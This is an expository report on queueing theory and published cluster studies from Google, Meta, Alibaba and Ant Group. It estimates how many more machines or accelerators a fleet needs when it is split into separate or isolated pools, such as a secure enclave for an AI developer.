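With a load of 1, a single line loses half of all calls, two lines lose a fifth, and three lose a sixteenth.

For servers, a job takes the place of a call. Zukerman's textbook, *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), lists how many servers are necessary to turn away less than 1% of jobs:

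| Offered load | Servers needed | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 66% |
| 100 | 117 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 1,029 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 9,970 | 99% |

The largest group needs fewer servers than its offered load, since the 1% of jobs that it turns away take up no servers.

Small groups of servers can handle much less load per server than large ones. According to Montana State University's *Erlang B Traffic Table*, ten servers can take a load of 4.46 at 1% blocking, while 100 servers can take 84. Ten separate groups of ten would take less than 45 in total, so joining the groups nearly doubles the work the same 100 servers can do.

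Engineers used such tables for decades without a general proof that combining groups helps. *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems* (Smith and Whitt, 1981) gave one for systems that turn calls away and for systems that make them wait. In the paper's example, one group has 10 lines and another has 8. A call can fail in one group while lines are free in the other, which can't happen in a single group of 18. In Montana State University's table, the two separate groups can handle a combined load of 7.6 at 1% blocking, and the combined group can handle 10.4.

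The proof requires that jobs in both groups last equally long on average and vary in the same way. Smith and Whitt warn that combining systems may otherwise be a disadvantage. A few very long jobs can occupy a shared group and hold up many short ones. This is a realistic worry for AI, where a training run may last months and an experiment an hour.

Erlang's formula also assumes steadier demand than the ten-tenant example does. When jobs arrive independently and each takes one server, the variance of demand equals its average, so a tenant that averages 100 servers has a standard deviation of 10 and needs 117 servers. The example used a standard deviation of 30, so the tenant needed 170. That standard deviation makes the variance nine times the average, as if every job took nine servers at once.

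Zukerman's textbook corrects for this with the Hayward approximation, which divides both the load and the number of servers by the ratio of variance to average, then applies Erlang's formula. The tenant with 170 servers and a load of 100 becomes a group of 19 servers with a load of 11. In the Montana table, 19 servers can take a load of 11.2 at 1% blocking, so the two methods agree closely in this case. A tenant with bursty demand behaves statistically like one with far fewer servers, so it gains more from joining a pool.

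### Work that can wait

So far, a job that finds no free server has counted as a failure, but many AI jobs can wait in a queue. Erlang's second formula, for this case, gives the share of jobs that have to wait. If only 1% of jobs may wait, ten servers can take a load of 4.1, according to Montana State University. If 40% may wait, they can take 8.0. Utilization nearly doubles, from 41% to 80%, without adding tenants or machines.

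Ten servers can be busier still. At a load of 9.5, they are in use 95% of the time, and 83% of jobs have to wait. If jobs last four hours on average, the average wait is 6.6 hours. That would be intolerable for a chatbot's users but may be acceptable for a batch of experiments.

If ten such clusters merged into one with 100 servers, still 95% busy, about half the jobs would have to wait and the average wait would fall to 24 minutes. Pooling helps here too, by shortening waits instead of reducing the number of machines. Waits fall because a single central queue prevents a server from being idle while jobs wait in another server's queue (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017, *Economies-of-scale in many-server queueing systems*).

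The general rule for a cluster with a queue is known as square-root staffing. For an offered load of A, the operator installs

A + β√A

servers, where β is a number that the operator chooses according to how much waiting is acceptable. Halfin and Whitt gave it a firm basis in 1981, in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*. Earlier mathematicians had studied two extremes of large systems. In one, nearly every arriving job had to wait, and in the other, almost none did. Halfin and Whitt found the case in between, in which the share of jobs that wait settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1 as the system grows. This happens only if the extra capacity grows with the square root of the load.

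With β = 1, about 22% of jobs have to wait. A load of 100 then requires 110 servers, which are 91% busy, and a load of 10,000 requires 10,100, which are 99% busy. With β = 0.5, half the jobs wait, and with β = 2, fewer than 3% do. The choice of β can greatly affect utilization in a small cluster but hardly changes it in a large one. Whitt's later paper, *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems*, adds that more variable arrivals or job lengths lower the utilization an operator can aim for at a given quality of service.

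van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compare this with two other rules. An operator that adds a fixed number of servers, however large the load, gets nearly full utilization but makes most jobs wait. One that adds a fixed percentage has almost no waiting in a large system, but the same percentage of servers always stands idle. A developer could reasonably use the first rule for experiments and something closer to square-root staffing for live requests.

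An isolated cluster of any size can stay almost fully busy if it has a long queue of non-urgent jobs, but its researchers would wait longer than they would in a larger pool.

### Jobs that need thousands of chips

Meta's research clusters have such a queue, yet their allocation rates were only 83% and 85%. Broken machines may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that a job often needs many machines at once, while the classical formulas assume it needs one.

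*Balanced Splitting* (2024), a study of how to schedule jobs of different sizes without queues, reports that logs from real systems contain jobs that need anywhere from one server to a few thousand. In *Zero Queueing for Multi-Server Jobs*, Wang, Xie and Harchol-Balter (2020) show that if every job needs half the servers, only two jobs can run at a time, so the cluster behaves like a system with two servers, even if it has a million.

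If every job on Meta's cluster of about 16,000 GPUs needed 4,000 GPUs, the cluster would behave like a system with four servers. By Montana State University's figures, it could be only 41% busy if the share of jobs that wait is to stay at 10%. Four such clusters joined into one would behave like 16 servers and could be 67% busy. In principle, a developer with very large jobs therefore has more to gain from pooling than the developer's size suggests, but fragmentation may prevent this gain because the free chips may be at different sites.

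Wang and colleagues also show that the queue is certain not to grow forever if the load, as a share of capacity, is less than 1 − m/n, where m is the number of servers that the largest job needs and n is the number in the cluster. If the largest job needs 4,000 GPUs on a cluster of 16,000, this limit is 75%. A cluster may be able to handle a higher load, but the result does not guarantee it.

Servers can sit idle when the next job in line needs more of them than are free. *Stability for Two-class Multiserver-job Systems* (Grosof, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2020) describes a cluster of 30 servers where each job needs either 3 or 10. Four small jobs and one large job are running, which leaves 8 servers free. The next job needs 10, so it has to wait. Two of the three small jobs behind it would fit, but they can't start because the cluster takes jobs in order of arrival.

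Grosof and colleagues calculate that a cluster can lose half or more of its capacity in this way. The loss tends to be worst when the largest job needs nearly the whole cluster. They cite studies of supercomputers where utilization was as low as 40%. The loss tends to be smaller when small jobs are also short, as they usually are in records from Google's clusters.

These results apply to schedulers that take jobs strictly in order. A scheduler that lets small jobs go first can fill many of the gaps, but a secure enclave may have few small jobs.

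### Peaks, chip types and shortages

The correlation between AI companies' demands is unknown, since the companies don't publish their hourly use. It is probably positive, because companies that serve the same countries have their busiest hours at the same time of day, and a popular new kind of product can raise demand for all of them at once. Differences in time zones and training schedules reduce the correlation. A pool of mostly AI developers would probably save less than one that also includes banks, retailers and universities, although those tenants may not need the same chips.

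Daily cycles also cause problems for the formulas. Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006), in *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System*, point out that standard queueing theory describes systems in a long-run steady state, and show how to adapt it to demand that follows a predictable daily pattern. A single σ for the whole day counts the nightly drop as random variation, but an operator who knows that 20,000 accelerators will be free at midnight can plan work for them. Tests on recorded workloads from real fleets avoid some of these problems because the records already include the daily cycle and any correlation.

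The formulas also treat all servers as interchangeable, but a program written for NVIDIA's GPUs won't run on Google's TPUs without changes, and a model that needs the memory of the newest chips may not fit on older ones. A cloud with several kinds of chip is therefore several smaller pools, and a developer that leaves it gives up a share in one of them. If the ten independent tenants were divided evenly between two kinds of chip, they would need 1,313 servers instead of 1,221. With five kinds and two tenants on each, they would need 1,494 and lose more than half the benefit of pooling.

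Each formula gives the number of machines to buy for a chosen level of service, but in a chip shortage a provider may not be able to buy that many. When the number of machines is fixed, pooling still helps by making shortages rarer. Suppose the ten independent tenants can get only 1,050 servers in total. If they shared the servers in a pool, they would be short about 30% of the time. If each left the pool with 105 servers, each would be short about 43% of the time.

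A developer might still prefer the separate 105 servers because it is certain to have them. In the pool, other tenants could be using every server when the developer needs them most. If every tenant has a long backlog of work that can wait, few machines sit idle in either arrangement, so leaving the pool reduces utilization very little while those backlogs last.

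## How many more machines are needed when a shared fleet is divided?

The pooling formulas depend on assumptions about how demand varies, which outsiders can't check for the large AI companies. Another approach is to take the work on a real fleet and count the machines it would need if the operator divided the fleet. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) did this for Google in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, and their experiments are still the closest thing to a controlled test.

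### Packing Google's jobs onto fewer machines

Borg is the software that assigns Google's jobs to machines. It groups the machines into cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. The researchers picked 15 cells with at least 5,000 machines each. For each cell, they used a record of all its jobs on the afternoon of October 1, 2014. The record included how much processor time and memory each job had requested, how much it was using, and which machines it could run on. Records from other times gave similar results.

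"Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg" measures how few machines each cell's jobs need, using a method called cell compaction. A simulator with Borg's own scheduling code removed machines at random, repacking all the jobs from scratch each time, until they no longer fitted. The result depends somewhat on which machines are removed, so the paper uses the 90th percentile of 11 trials per cell, which is close to the worst trial. It chose a high percentile on the reasoning that an administrator would want to be fairly sure the work would fit.

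To find how many more machines a division requires, they compared the number needed in a single cell with the number needed in separate cells. The jobs and the scheduler were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the division.

The experiments use the compacted cell as their baseline. Google's real cells are larger because the company keeps headroom for growth, failures and sudden demand. Each separate cell would need its own headroom, so the experiments may understate how many more machines a divided fleet needs.

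### Services and batch jobs apart

Most of Google's higher-priority jobs, which it calls "production", are services that run all the time, such as Gmail and web search. Most of the other jobs are batch work, which takes from a few seconds to a few days and can tolerate delays. Many companies run production and non-production jobs on separate clusters. If Google did the same, the median cell would need 20–30% more machines.

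The increase happens because production jobs request enough capacity for rare peaks and usually leave much of it unused. Borg estimates what each job will really use, adds a safety margin, and lets batch jobs use the rest. If a production job suddenly needs all the capacity it requested, Borg slows down or kills the batch jobs on that machine.

Suppose production jobs have requested 80 machines' worth of capacity but need only 60, including the margin, and batch jobs need 40. On a shared cell, 20 machines' worth of batch work fits into the unused part of the production requests, so 100 machines are enough. Separate cells would need 80 and 40 machines, for a total of 120, or 20% more.

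In Google's median cell, about 20% of the workload ran in capacity that Borg had reclaimed in this way. Giving that work its own machines would enlarge the cell by roughly 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%, the middle of the measured 20–30% range. Reclaiming therefore probably explains most of that increase.

### Private cells for large users

Thousands of users share most of Google's Borg cells. Google tested what would happen in five cells if every large user moved to a private cell. A user counted as large if its jobs used at least 100 tebibytes of memory, about as much as 1,600 machines with 64 gigabytes each. Moving these users would require 2–16 times as many cells and 20–150% more machines.

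This is the published experiment that most resembles an AI developer leaving a shared cloud, but between one and 15 users left each cell at once. Verma and colleagues don't state how many departures caused each increase. If the lowest figures came from the same cell, one departure raised the number of machines needed by 20%. If the highest figures came from the same cell, 15 departures raised it by 150%, an average of 10% of the original cell per departure.

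Both figures are larger than the 5% increase in the earlier example of ten independent tenants, which assumed that each tenant's machines are interchangeable and that its work fits onto them perfectly. Dividing Borg's fleet also stops users from running batch jobs on capacity that others have requested but aren't using. A user with mostly production jobs has too little batch work to fill its own unused capacity, while a user with mostly batch jobs leaves little of its capacity unused.

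### Two, five or ten smaller cells

A third experiment tested the effect of size alone. The researchers shuffled each cell's jobs and divided them evenly among 2, 5 or 10 smaller cells, so that each had about the same mix of work. They published the increases in machine count only as charts and summarized them as "significantly more machines". They attribute the increases mainly to fragmentation, since a machine with enough free processor time and memory for a large task is harder to find in a small cell.

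Google's cluster manager, Borg, reduces fragmentation by letting users request processor time in thousandths of a core and memory by the byte. When researchers rounded production requests up to the next power of two, the median cell needed 30–50% more resources. Public clouds commonly rent machines in fixed sizes, so they already lose some of the benefit that Google gets from its large cells. A tenant that leaves such a cloud therefore gives up less of that benefit than a team that leaves Borg.

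### The cost of sharing a machine

Jobs on the same machine compete for its memory and caches, which slows them down. The researchers sampled about 12,000 production tasks over a week and compared processor cycles per instruction in shared and dedicated cells. Performance was about 3% worse in the shared cells.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the dedicated cells run different programs, and Google may have moved its most sensitive programs there. So the researchers also measured the small management program that runs on every Borg machine. It ran 19% faster in dedicated cells, although they think this somewhat overstates the difference because it gives too much weight to lightly loaded machines.

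If separate cells need 25% more machines but each machine is 3% faster, the net increase is 1.25 / 1.03 − 1 = 21%. If each machine is 19% faster, the net increase is 5%. The researchers conclude that sharing saves machines even on their least favorable result, and the saving is large for private cells at the upper end of the range. For a division into production and batch work, the saving would be small if the 19% figure were right.

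### Why Google's percentages don't transfer to AI clusters

Half of Google's machines ran nine or more tasks at once, and a fifth of the nonproduction tasks requested less than a tenth of a processor core. AI jobs are much larger. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that every training job at Meta uses at least one full GPU. Jobs that take whole GPUs or whole servers leave the scheduler no small gaps to fill, and they interfere with each other less. An AI developer that left a shared pool would therefore lose less packing efficiency, and gain less speed, than one running small tasks like Google's.

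Reclaiming is also harder on accelerators. A processor core can switch between programs in a fraction of a second, but an AI model's weights have to be in an accelerator's memory before it can answer a request. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that an 80-gigabyte GPU holds at most two models of 14 billion parameters at the usual 16-bit precision. Larger models fill several GPUs by themselves. If a model is idle for ten seconds, the operator can't simply lend half of its memory to another program. Since reclaiming accounts for most of the extra machines Google would need to separate production from batch work, the same division could require far fewer extra machines on accelerators whose idle capacity isn't lent out.

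*DeepShare*, a 2026 paper on scheduling, reports that operators commonly split GPU clusters into virtual clusters with fixed quotas for isolation and fairness, and that this makes it difficult for one tenant to use another's idle machines. A tenant that already has a fixed quota therefore gives up little sharing by moving to an isolated site of the same size.

The Borg figures are therefore probably too high for a single AI developer that leaves a cloud. Omitting headroom makes them lower, but the headroom would have to be very large to offset the other factors.

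### Rarely used models

Recent systems can share accelerators among models by switching quickly between them. Alibaba, whose cloud offers thousands of models, had reserved GPUs for each one. Xiang and colleagues report that 94% of the 779 models in one sample received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

Aegaeon, Alibaba's system, lets several models take turns on the same GPUs. Earlier systems switched models only after finishing a request, which limits the savings. If each of M models receives λ requests per second and a request takes T seconds, the average number of models with a request in progress is

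M × (1 − e^(−λT))

If 100 models each receive 0.037 requests per second and each request takes 16.8 seconds, about 46 models are busy at any time. The operator needs about 46 GPUs, even though the models together receive fewer than four requests a second. Aegaeon can interrupt a model in the middle of an answer, run another briefly and then return to the first. In tests, it served up to seven models per GPU.

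When Alibaba pooled GPUs for 47 rarely used models, the number of GPUs they used fell by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. Keeping the models separate had therefore taken 460% more GPUs. Average GPU activity over 70 hours was 48%, up from 13–34% on the machines the researchers measured beforehand. Activity thus rose by a factor of 1.4 to 3.6, while the number of GPUs fell by a factor of 5.6. Pooling may not explain the whole reduction, since Alibaba may also have removed redundant machines, but activity is only a rough guide to how much work a GPU does.

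The 82% reduction applies only to the rarely used models. If Alibaba achieved it for all of them, the GPUs serving them would fall from 17.7% of the current fleet to about 3%, and the whole fleet would shrink by about 15%. A fleet without this kind of sharing would need 17% more GPUs than one with it.

An AI developer that moves to an isolated cluster would lose hardly any of this saving, because it could run the same software there and switch machines between its own models. The leading developers also serve most of their customers with a few popular models, which leave machines idle less often. Their old model versions and research variants are closer to Alibaba's case. A developer would lose some of the saving if it had to split its rarely used models across the secure boundary.

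### Lending GPUs for seconds or hours

In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar fleet at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Its platform reserves separate GPUs for online models, which answer customers immediately, for batch requests and for reinforcement learning. The researchers replayed a week of requests for 223 mostly little-used online models on 1,100 GPUs and calculated how much of the models' GPU time could be used for other work.

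If a model's GPUs become available for batch work after 60 seconds without a request, and the model can resume in five seconds, 38% of GPU time is available. That is equivalent to 417 GPUs running around the clock. Choosing the best waiting time for each model in hindsight raises the available share to 46%. If Ant Group instead bought 417 GPUs for the batch work, its total would rise by 38%, from 1,100 to 1,517.

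Shi and colleagues call these figures upper bounds. They assume there is always enough batch work to fill the gaps, all copies of a model are idle at the same time, and free GPUs are never too scattered to use. In the published tests of lending, the system ran on only one eight-GPU machine.

The result depends heavily on how fast a sleeping model can wake. ModelLess keeps the model's weights in the server's ordinary memory, so a large model can wake in about four seconds. If the server has to load the model from disk, which takes about four minutes, less than 8% of GPU time can be lent without breaking the promises made to customers. The median idle period lasts about a minute, although 59% of idle GPU time falls in periods longer than an hour.

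Security measures could slow down each exchange in a secure cluster. For example, an operator might have to erase a GPU's memory and check its software before assigning the GPU to work at another security level. Most of the benefit might survive if this takes a few seconds, but Ant Group's figures suggest that very little would if it takes several minutes. Under the draft SL5 standard, exchanges between an enclave and the ordinary fleet would probably take far longer, because the hardware itself has to meet different requirements.

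About 3,000 more GPUs in the wider group of models served no customer requests. Ant Group kept the models on them loaded for later tests or in case it had to return to an earlier version. A company can therefore waste a great deal of hardware even without a security boundary, and an isolated site could partly offset its losses by managing its machines better.

### Urgent and patient requests

*Niyama* (2025) compares separate and shared GPUs for three classes of requests with different deadlines. At a steady total of 50 requests per second, sharing reduced the number of A100 GPUs needed by 13–32%, depending on the data, so separate groups would need 15–47% more. Part of the saving comes from the system's scheduling rather than from sharing itself. The system processes larger pieces of work at once whenever deadlines allow, which uses the GPUs more efficiently. The saving doesn't come from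 peaks at different times, because the load was steady.

Microsoft's workloads show the daily cycle more clearly. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes interactive requests that rise by day and fall by night, and batch requests that stay fairly steady all week. When each type has its own GPUs, the interactive GPUs are badly underused outside peak hours. In simulations with over 10 million real requests, the paper's system sent batch requests to GPUs with little interactive work and used up to 25% fewer GPU-hours. The system also forecasts demand and moves models between regions, so 25% is an upper limit on the benefit of merging the two groups of GPUs.

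A developer that moves research behind an air gap and keeps serving customers outside it would divide its fleet in a similar way. If it kept both urgent work and work that can wait on each side, each side could still do most of this sharing on its own.

### Merging Facebook's private pools

Facebook, now Meta, merged machines that it had previously kept apart. *Twine* (Tang, Yu et al., 2020) describes the system that manages its shared infrastructure. In 2018, most of the company's machines were in hundreds of private pools, many customized for one kind of work. Between January 2019 and October 2020, the shared pool grew from 15% to 56% of the fleet.

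Each private pool had kept its own reserves for software updates, maintenance, failures and growth. According to Tang and colleagues, combining these reserves improved utilization by about 3%, but they don't specify whether they mean three percentage points or 3% of the previous level. The shared pool's processors were about 30% busy, so a gain of three percentage points would be a rise from 27% to 30%, and separate pools would need 11% more machines. If the gain was 3% of the previous level, they would need 3% more. Both figures are far below Google's for private cells, perhaps because Facebook mostly gave each job a small machine instead of packing many jobs onto a large one.

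The private pools also caused delays when Facebook replaced old hardware. In 2016, it had to ask the owners of thousands of jobs to move their jobs out of a cluster. Owners completed half the requests within about a week, but the last took 87 days, and much of the cluster stood idle in the meantime. The shared system can move jobs to free machines elsewhere without asking their owners. A developer with a single isolated site would have nowhere to move its jobs.

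A large product group at Facebook offers a closer comparison to a tenant that leaves a shared fleet. The group, whose work included ad delivery and training AI models, ran on hundreds of thousands of machines, but the company guaranteed it only 55% of them. The group borrowed the other 45% from reserves, from services that needed fewer machines at quiet times, and from other teams that weren't using their full quotas.

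If this group had moved to its own cluster and replaced every borrowed machine, it would have needed 82% more machines than its guaranteed share (45 / 55). This surely overestimates the loss. Some of the group's services lowered their quality when there was nothing to borrow, so the group might not have thought it worth buying machines for all the work it ran on borrowed ones. But the example shows that a tenant can depend heavily on a shared pool even when its guaranteed machines look like a private cluster.

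### Training jobs in the wrong region

Before Meta introduced MAST, its system for placing AI training jobs, staff chose a region for their training data and ran their jobs there, because reading the data from another region would be too slow. In the most overloaded region, high-priority demand for GPUs was 2.63 times the supply, while GPUs in other regions could sit idle. After Meta began placing data automatically across regions, the ratio fell to 0.98.

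Choudhury and colleagues don't calculate how many machines this saved. The total number of GPUs and the total demand could have stayed the same while the queues became shorter. Meta's training clusters are always full because low-priority experiments use whatever capacity the urgent jobs leave free. With so much work waiting, a bad division delays important jobs more than it leaves machines idle.

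A simulation replayed eight hours of real jobs with two scheduling methods. MAST sends a job to a region only when the job can start there, while a simpler method immediately assigns each job to the region with the lowest demand relative to its supply. Fewer than 1.3% of jobs missed their start-time target with MAST. With the simpler method, up to half of the high-priority jobs missed it during busy hours, often because they were waiting in a region where they couldn't displace less important work.

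An air gap would be a much stricter division than either method. MAST can choose between regions because Meta keeps extra copies of its training data, which increase the storage it needs by 75–125%, and moves hundreds of petabytes between regions every day. An air-gapped site couldn't take part in those transfers.

The ratio of 2.63 also shows how badly a large company can misjudge where it will need hardware. Meta bought its hardware over many years as needs arose, and the result didn't match later demand. The formulas for dividing a fleet assumed that the developer knows the average demand on each side. But a developer that has to choose the size of an enclave years in advance could make a mistake similar to Meta's, and it couldn't easily correct the mistake by moving jobs.

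Meta still keeps AI training and other work in separate clusters, because online services should be spread across a site to survive power failures, while training jobs run best on machines close together. But software revises the boundaries between clusters about every 30 minutes and can move machines from one cluster to another.

### Which figures fit a single developer?

To compare the results, the table converts each into the number of extra machines that the separate arrangement needs.

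| What stays separate | Extra machines | Similarity to one AI developer leaving a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Production and batch work (Verma and colleagues) | 20–30% | Low. Closer to splitting a developer's own serving and research, on ordinary processors |
| Large users (Verma and colleagues) | 20–150% | Fairly high, but up to 15 users leave at once, on ordinary processors |
| Rarely used models (Xiang and colleagues) | 460% for those models, perhaps 17% for the fleet | Low. The developer can share GPUs among its own models |
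| Idle online models and batch work (Shi and colleagues) | Up to 38% | Low. Closer to splitting a developer's own work |
| Requests with different deadlines (*Niyama*) | 15–47% | Low. Closer to splitting a developer's own work |
| Interactive and batch requests (Jaiswal and colleagues) | Up to 33%, including other improvements | Low. Closer to splitting a developer's own work |
| Reserves of private pools (Tang and colleagues) | About 3% or 11% | Moderate, but many pools merge, on ordinary processors |
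| Training jobs in different regions (Choudhury and colleagues) | Not measured | Low. Closer to dividing a developer's own sites |

None of these studies removed one large AI developer from a GPU cloud and counted the machines each then needed. A cloud provider could do this with Google's method. Using a record of its GPU jobs, it would compact the cloud with and without the developer's jobs, and compact those jobs separately. To account for demand that peaks at different times, it would have to repeat this for many hours of the week.

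The results on accelerators mostly concern a company's own work, and several show increases of about 15% to 50% in the number of machines needed. These increases apply only to the machines that do the serving and batch work. If those machines make up 40% of a developer's hardware and separating the work requires 30% more of them, the fleet grows by 12%. A large training run that occupies the rest for months would add little to the increase, because it leaves almost no idle time for other work to use.

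Even the 12% figure applies only if the security boundary separates the two kinds of work. Under the draft SL5 standard, batch jobs for a protected model could stay in its enclave and run during quiet hours. The developer would lose more if the enclave served only the model's internal users, while the batch work that could have used its idle machines ran on ordinary models outside.

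## How busy are shared and dedicated AI clusters in practice?

Records from working clusters show how busy the machines already are, whereas Google's Borg experiments and the later simulations estimate how many machines a fleet would need if its operator divided it. Companies publish few utilization records and use different measures, so direct comparisons between clusters are rarely possible.

Almost all the records come from clusters that serve one company or one university. Cloud providers seldom disclose what share of their accelerators customers are renting, so outsiders can't compare dedicated clusters with public clouds on the same measure. The records still help show whether a cluster without outside customers can stay busy, and what keeps it busy.

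### Alibaba's shared fleet

The largest public record of an AI fleet covers 155,410 accelerators at Alibaba over six months of 2025 (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*). The fleet serves 81 of the company's departments, in fields such as e-commerce, advertising and logistics, and each rents accelerators from a central service up to a fixed quota. Online inference makes up 55% of the work, batch inference 22% and training 20%. The record leaves out the training of the largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters, so the fleet resembles an AI developer's serving and research machines more than its main training site.

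High-priority jobs, which the scheduler does not interrupt, take up 68% of the fleet. Low-priority jobs raise the allocation rate to 93%. They cost users less, but the scheduler interrupts them when a high-priority job needs their machines. Nearly all batch inference is low-priority, while nearly all online inference and most training are high-priority.

Users told Li and colleagues that they reserve more GPUs than they normally need so that they have enough for the busiest hours of the day, failures, and special events. At quiet times, a department can release some of its GPUs to low-priority jobs in return for a rebate. Around midnight, these releases reach up to 10,000 GPU-hours. If that is an hourly count, it equals 10,000 GPUs, or about 6% of the fleet.

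The spare capacity also keeps waits short. The median job waited one second for its machines, and 90% of high-priority tasks got theirs within 101 seconds. Meta's research clusters are fuller, at 83% and 85%, which leaves little spare capacity, so Alibaba's 68% may result from keeping machines free to start urgent work at once.

Low-priority jobs occupied 25% of Alibaba's fleet, or about 39,000 accelerators. To run them on separate machines, Alibaba would need 25% more accelerators if every separate machine always had a job, or 37% more (0.25 / 0.68) if only 68% had one at any time. The lower figure is probably closer, because batch jobs can wait in a queue and fill nearly every machine.

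Usage varies widely around the fleet average, depending on the chip. More than 99% of jobs request a specific type of chip, compared with 6% in an earlier study, so the fleet works more like a dozen separate pools than one. High-priority jobs take up 87% of the A10s, modest NVIDIA chips that mostly run older kinds of models, but only 55% of the much more powerful H800s. With low-priority jobs included, the rates are 97% and 87%.

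Only 43% of the least popular type of chip, from a maker other than NVIDIA, was allocated to high-priority jobs. Generative models initially ran on this chip at 80% of the speed they reached on a comparable NVIDIA chip, although the NVIDIA chip had worse specifications on paper. After Alibaba's engineers adapted the software, high-priority jobs requested 2.5 times as many of the non-NVIDIA chips. Better software thus put to use machines that had sat idle even with a larger number of tenants.

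### Free GPUs that jobs can't use

Some of Alibaba's idle GPUs could not be used by the jobs that were waiting. Li and colleagues found that about 5% of the idle GPUs were unusable for a job that needs one GPU and eight CPU cores, rising to 28% for a job that needs eight GPUs and 128 cores on one server. Often a server had enough free GPUs, but other jobs were using too many of its cores. For requests with fewer cores per GPU, the main problem was that the free GPUs were on different servers.

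Most idle GPUs could therefore still take a job that fits on one server. Larger jobs were harder to place because their users often want all the GPUs under one network switch, which speeds up data exchange by 27%. Li and colleagues counted how many 128-GPU jobs would fit on the idle machines. The idle NVIDIA H20s had room for 32 such jobs if each could spread across switches, but only 17 if each had to stay under one switch. The idle A100s, of which there were at least 1,024, had room for eight jobs spread across switches but none under one switch.

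A job of 128 GPUs is small for a leading AI developer. When Li and colleagues doubled the job size to 256 GPUs, the H20s had room for 15 jobs if each could span several switches, but only four if each had to stay within one. A dedicated cluster with one type of chip and a network designed for large runs should lose less capacity this way, whether or not it is isolated.

The scheduler also affects how many free GPUs are usable. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *COMPASS-ABS*, distinguish between partly filled servers that no scheduler could avoid and those that result from poor placement. Most training programs divide their GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight, each on a single server, and these sizes fit evenly into an eight-GPU server. Other sizes made up less than half a percent of groups in the two production records they examined. They prove that if every group larger than one GPU has two,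 four or eight GPUs, careful placement and repacking leave at most two avoidable partly filled servers in a cluster of any size.

The cluster of 100 servers, each with seven GPUs in use and one free, has 700 busy GPUs. If they all run single-GPU jobs, the scheduler could move the jobs onto 88 servers, leaving 12 whole servers free for larger jobs without any new hardware.

Real schedulers can't move every job. At Alibaba, 40% of tasks have to stay where they are because they are business-critical. In a replay of two months of records, Alibaba's repacking software reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20%. An isolated site that mainly trains models might do better, since training jobs can restart from a checkpoint on another server.

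### Long queues and quiet chips

A long queue usually means that nearly every machine has a job, but those jobs may use very little of their chips' capacity. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, recorded the activity of each GPU in a 319-GPU university cluster ten times a second for ten days in fall 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that requested one GPU and about two days for jobs that requested several. Yet average compute activity across the cluster was 29%, and jobs used 16% of the GPU memory.

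Sheinberg and colleagues used a stricter measure than usual, called SM activity. It takes into account how many of a GPU's processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors or SMs, are working. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool can show an A100 as 100% busy when a program is using only one of its 108 SMs. Sheinberg and colleagues' 29% is therefore not comparable with the 61% from the other university cluster, which uses a looser definition of activity.

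Half of the jobs averaged less than 5% SM activity, but many of those were short and wasted little GPU time. About one job in seven lasted less than a minute and never used its GPU, and these jobs took up only 0.02% of the reserved GPU time. Jobs of any length that left their GPUs completely idle took up 2.8%. Most of the unused capacity must therefore have been in jobs that did some work but used only part of a chip or paused often.

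The cluster is also a poor guide to how busy an AI laboratory's GPUs would be. Chemists and chemical engineers used 61% of its GPU time, and computer scientists used 5%. A scientist with a small simulation may need a GPU but be unable to use its full capacity, while engineers at an AI developer spend months adapting a large training run to their chips.

The university's scheduler also had to rely on users' advance estimates of how long their jobs would run, and only about 20% of these were within a factor of two. A third of jobs ran until they hit their time limit. Without accurate estimates, a scheduler can't safely fit a short job into the gap before a large one starts, because the short job might not end in time. Better estimates would help a closed cluster as much as an open one.

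How much time GPUs spend idle also depends on the kind of work. On the university cluster of 756 GPUs, Lei and colleagues measured the share of each job's energy that the GPUs used while a program was loaded but almost idle. It was 6% for training and 7% for batch inference, but 48% for long-running serving jobs. Requests to a served model arrive in bursts, and the model has to stay loaded between them. When the researchers replayed request patterns from industry, the share ranged from 7% to 65%.

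Utilization was also low in Alibaba's fleet, where the median SM utilization of online inference jobs was only 6%. Generative models filled 94% of the GPU memory but used only 5% of the computing capacity, so there was no room for a second large model beside them. Smaller, older models could in principle use the idle processors, but programs that share a GPU can slow each other down, and users of online services expect quick answers. Alibaba's departments therefore rarely let two jobs share a GPU.

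These serving GPUs count as fully allocated while the service runs. If a developer moved the same service to an isolated site with the same number of requests per GPU, utilization would be about as low as before. Isolation would lower it further only if requests fell while the number of GPUs stayed the same, for example because outside customers could no longer reach the model.

Job size can affect utilization even when a cluster has a single tenant. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one project used to develop a language model. Small jobs were the most common, but large jobs used most of the GPU time. The large jobs kept their GPUs busy, while the small ones spent most of their time at low utilization. A dedicated cluster built for large training runs could therefore keep its GPUs busier than a shared cluster that mostly runs small experiments.

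Jobs that never start properly can also count toward a high allocation rate. Zhang and Liao simulated how a scheduler would admit batches of jobs from Alibaba's records. The jobs took up 98.5% of the GPUs, but jobs that would never become ready to compute held 44% of the cluster. When the scheduler gave priority to the jobs that seemed most likely to start, this share fell to 27%.

The 44% probably overstates the loss. The simulation evaluates each batch only at admission, so it doesn't account for how soon a failed job releases its GPUs. Demand was also well above capacity in most runs. When demand equaled capacity, the better order reduced the share by only 2.4 percentage points.

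### Older records and surveys

Before Alibaba published its 2025 record, researchers mostly relied on much smaller ones. The best known come from Microsoft's Philly cluster (published in 2019), SenseTime's Helios clusters (2021) and the Acme clusters of a Shanghai laboratory (2024). Helios had 6,416 GPUs and Acme had 4,704, so Alibaba's fleet is more than 20 times as large as either.

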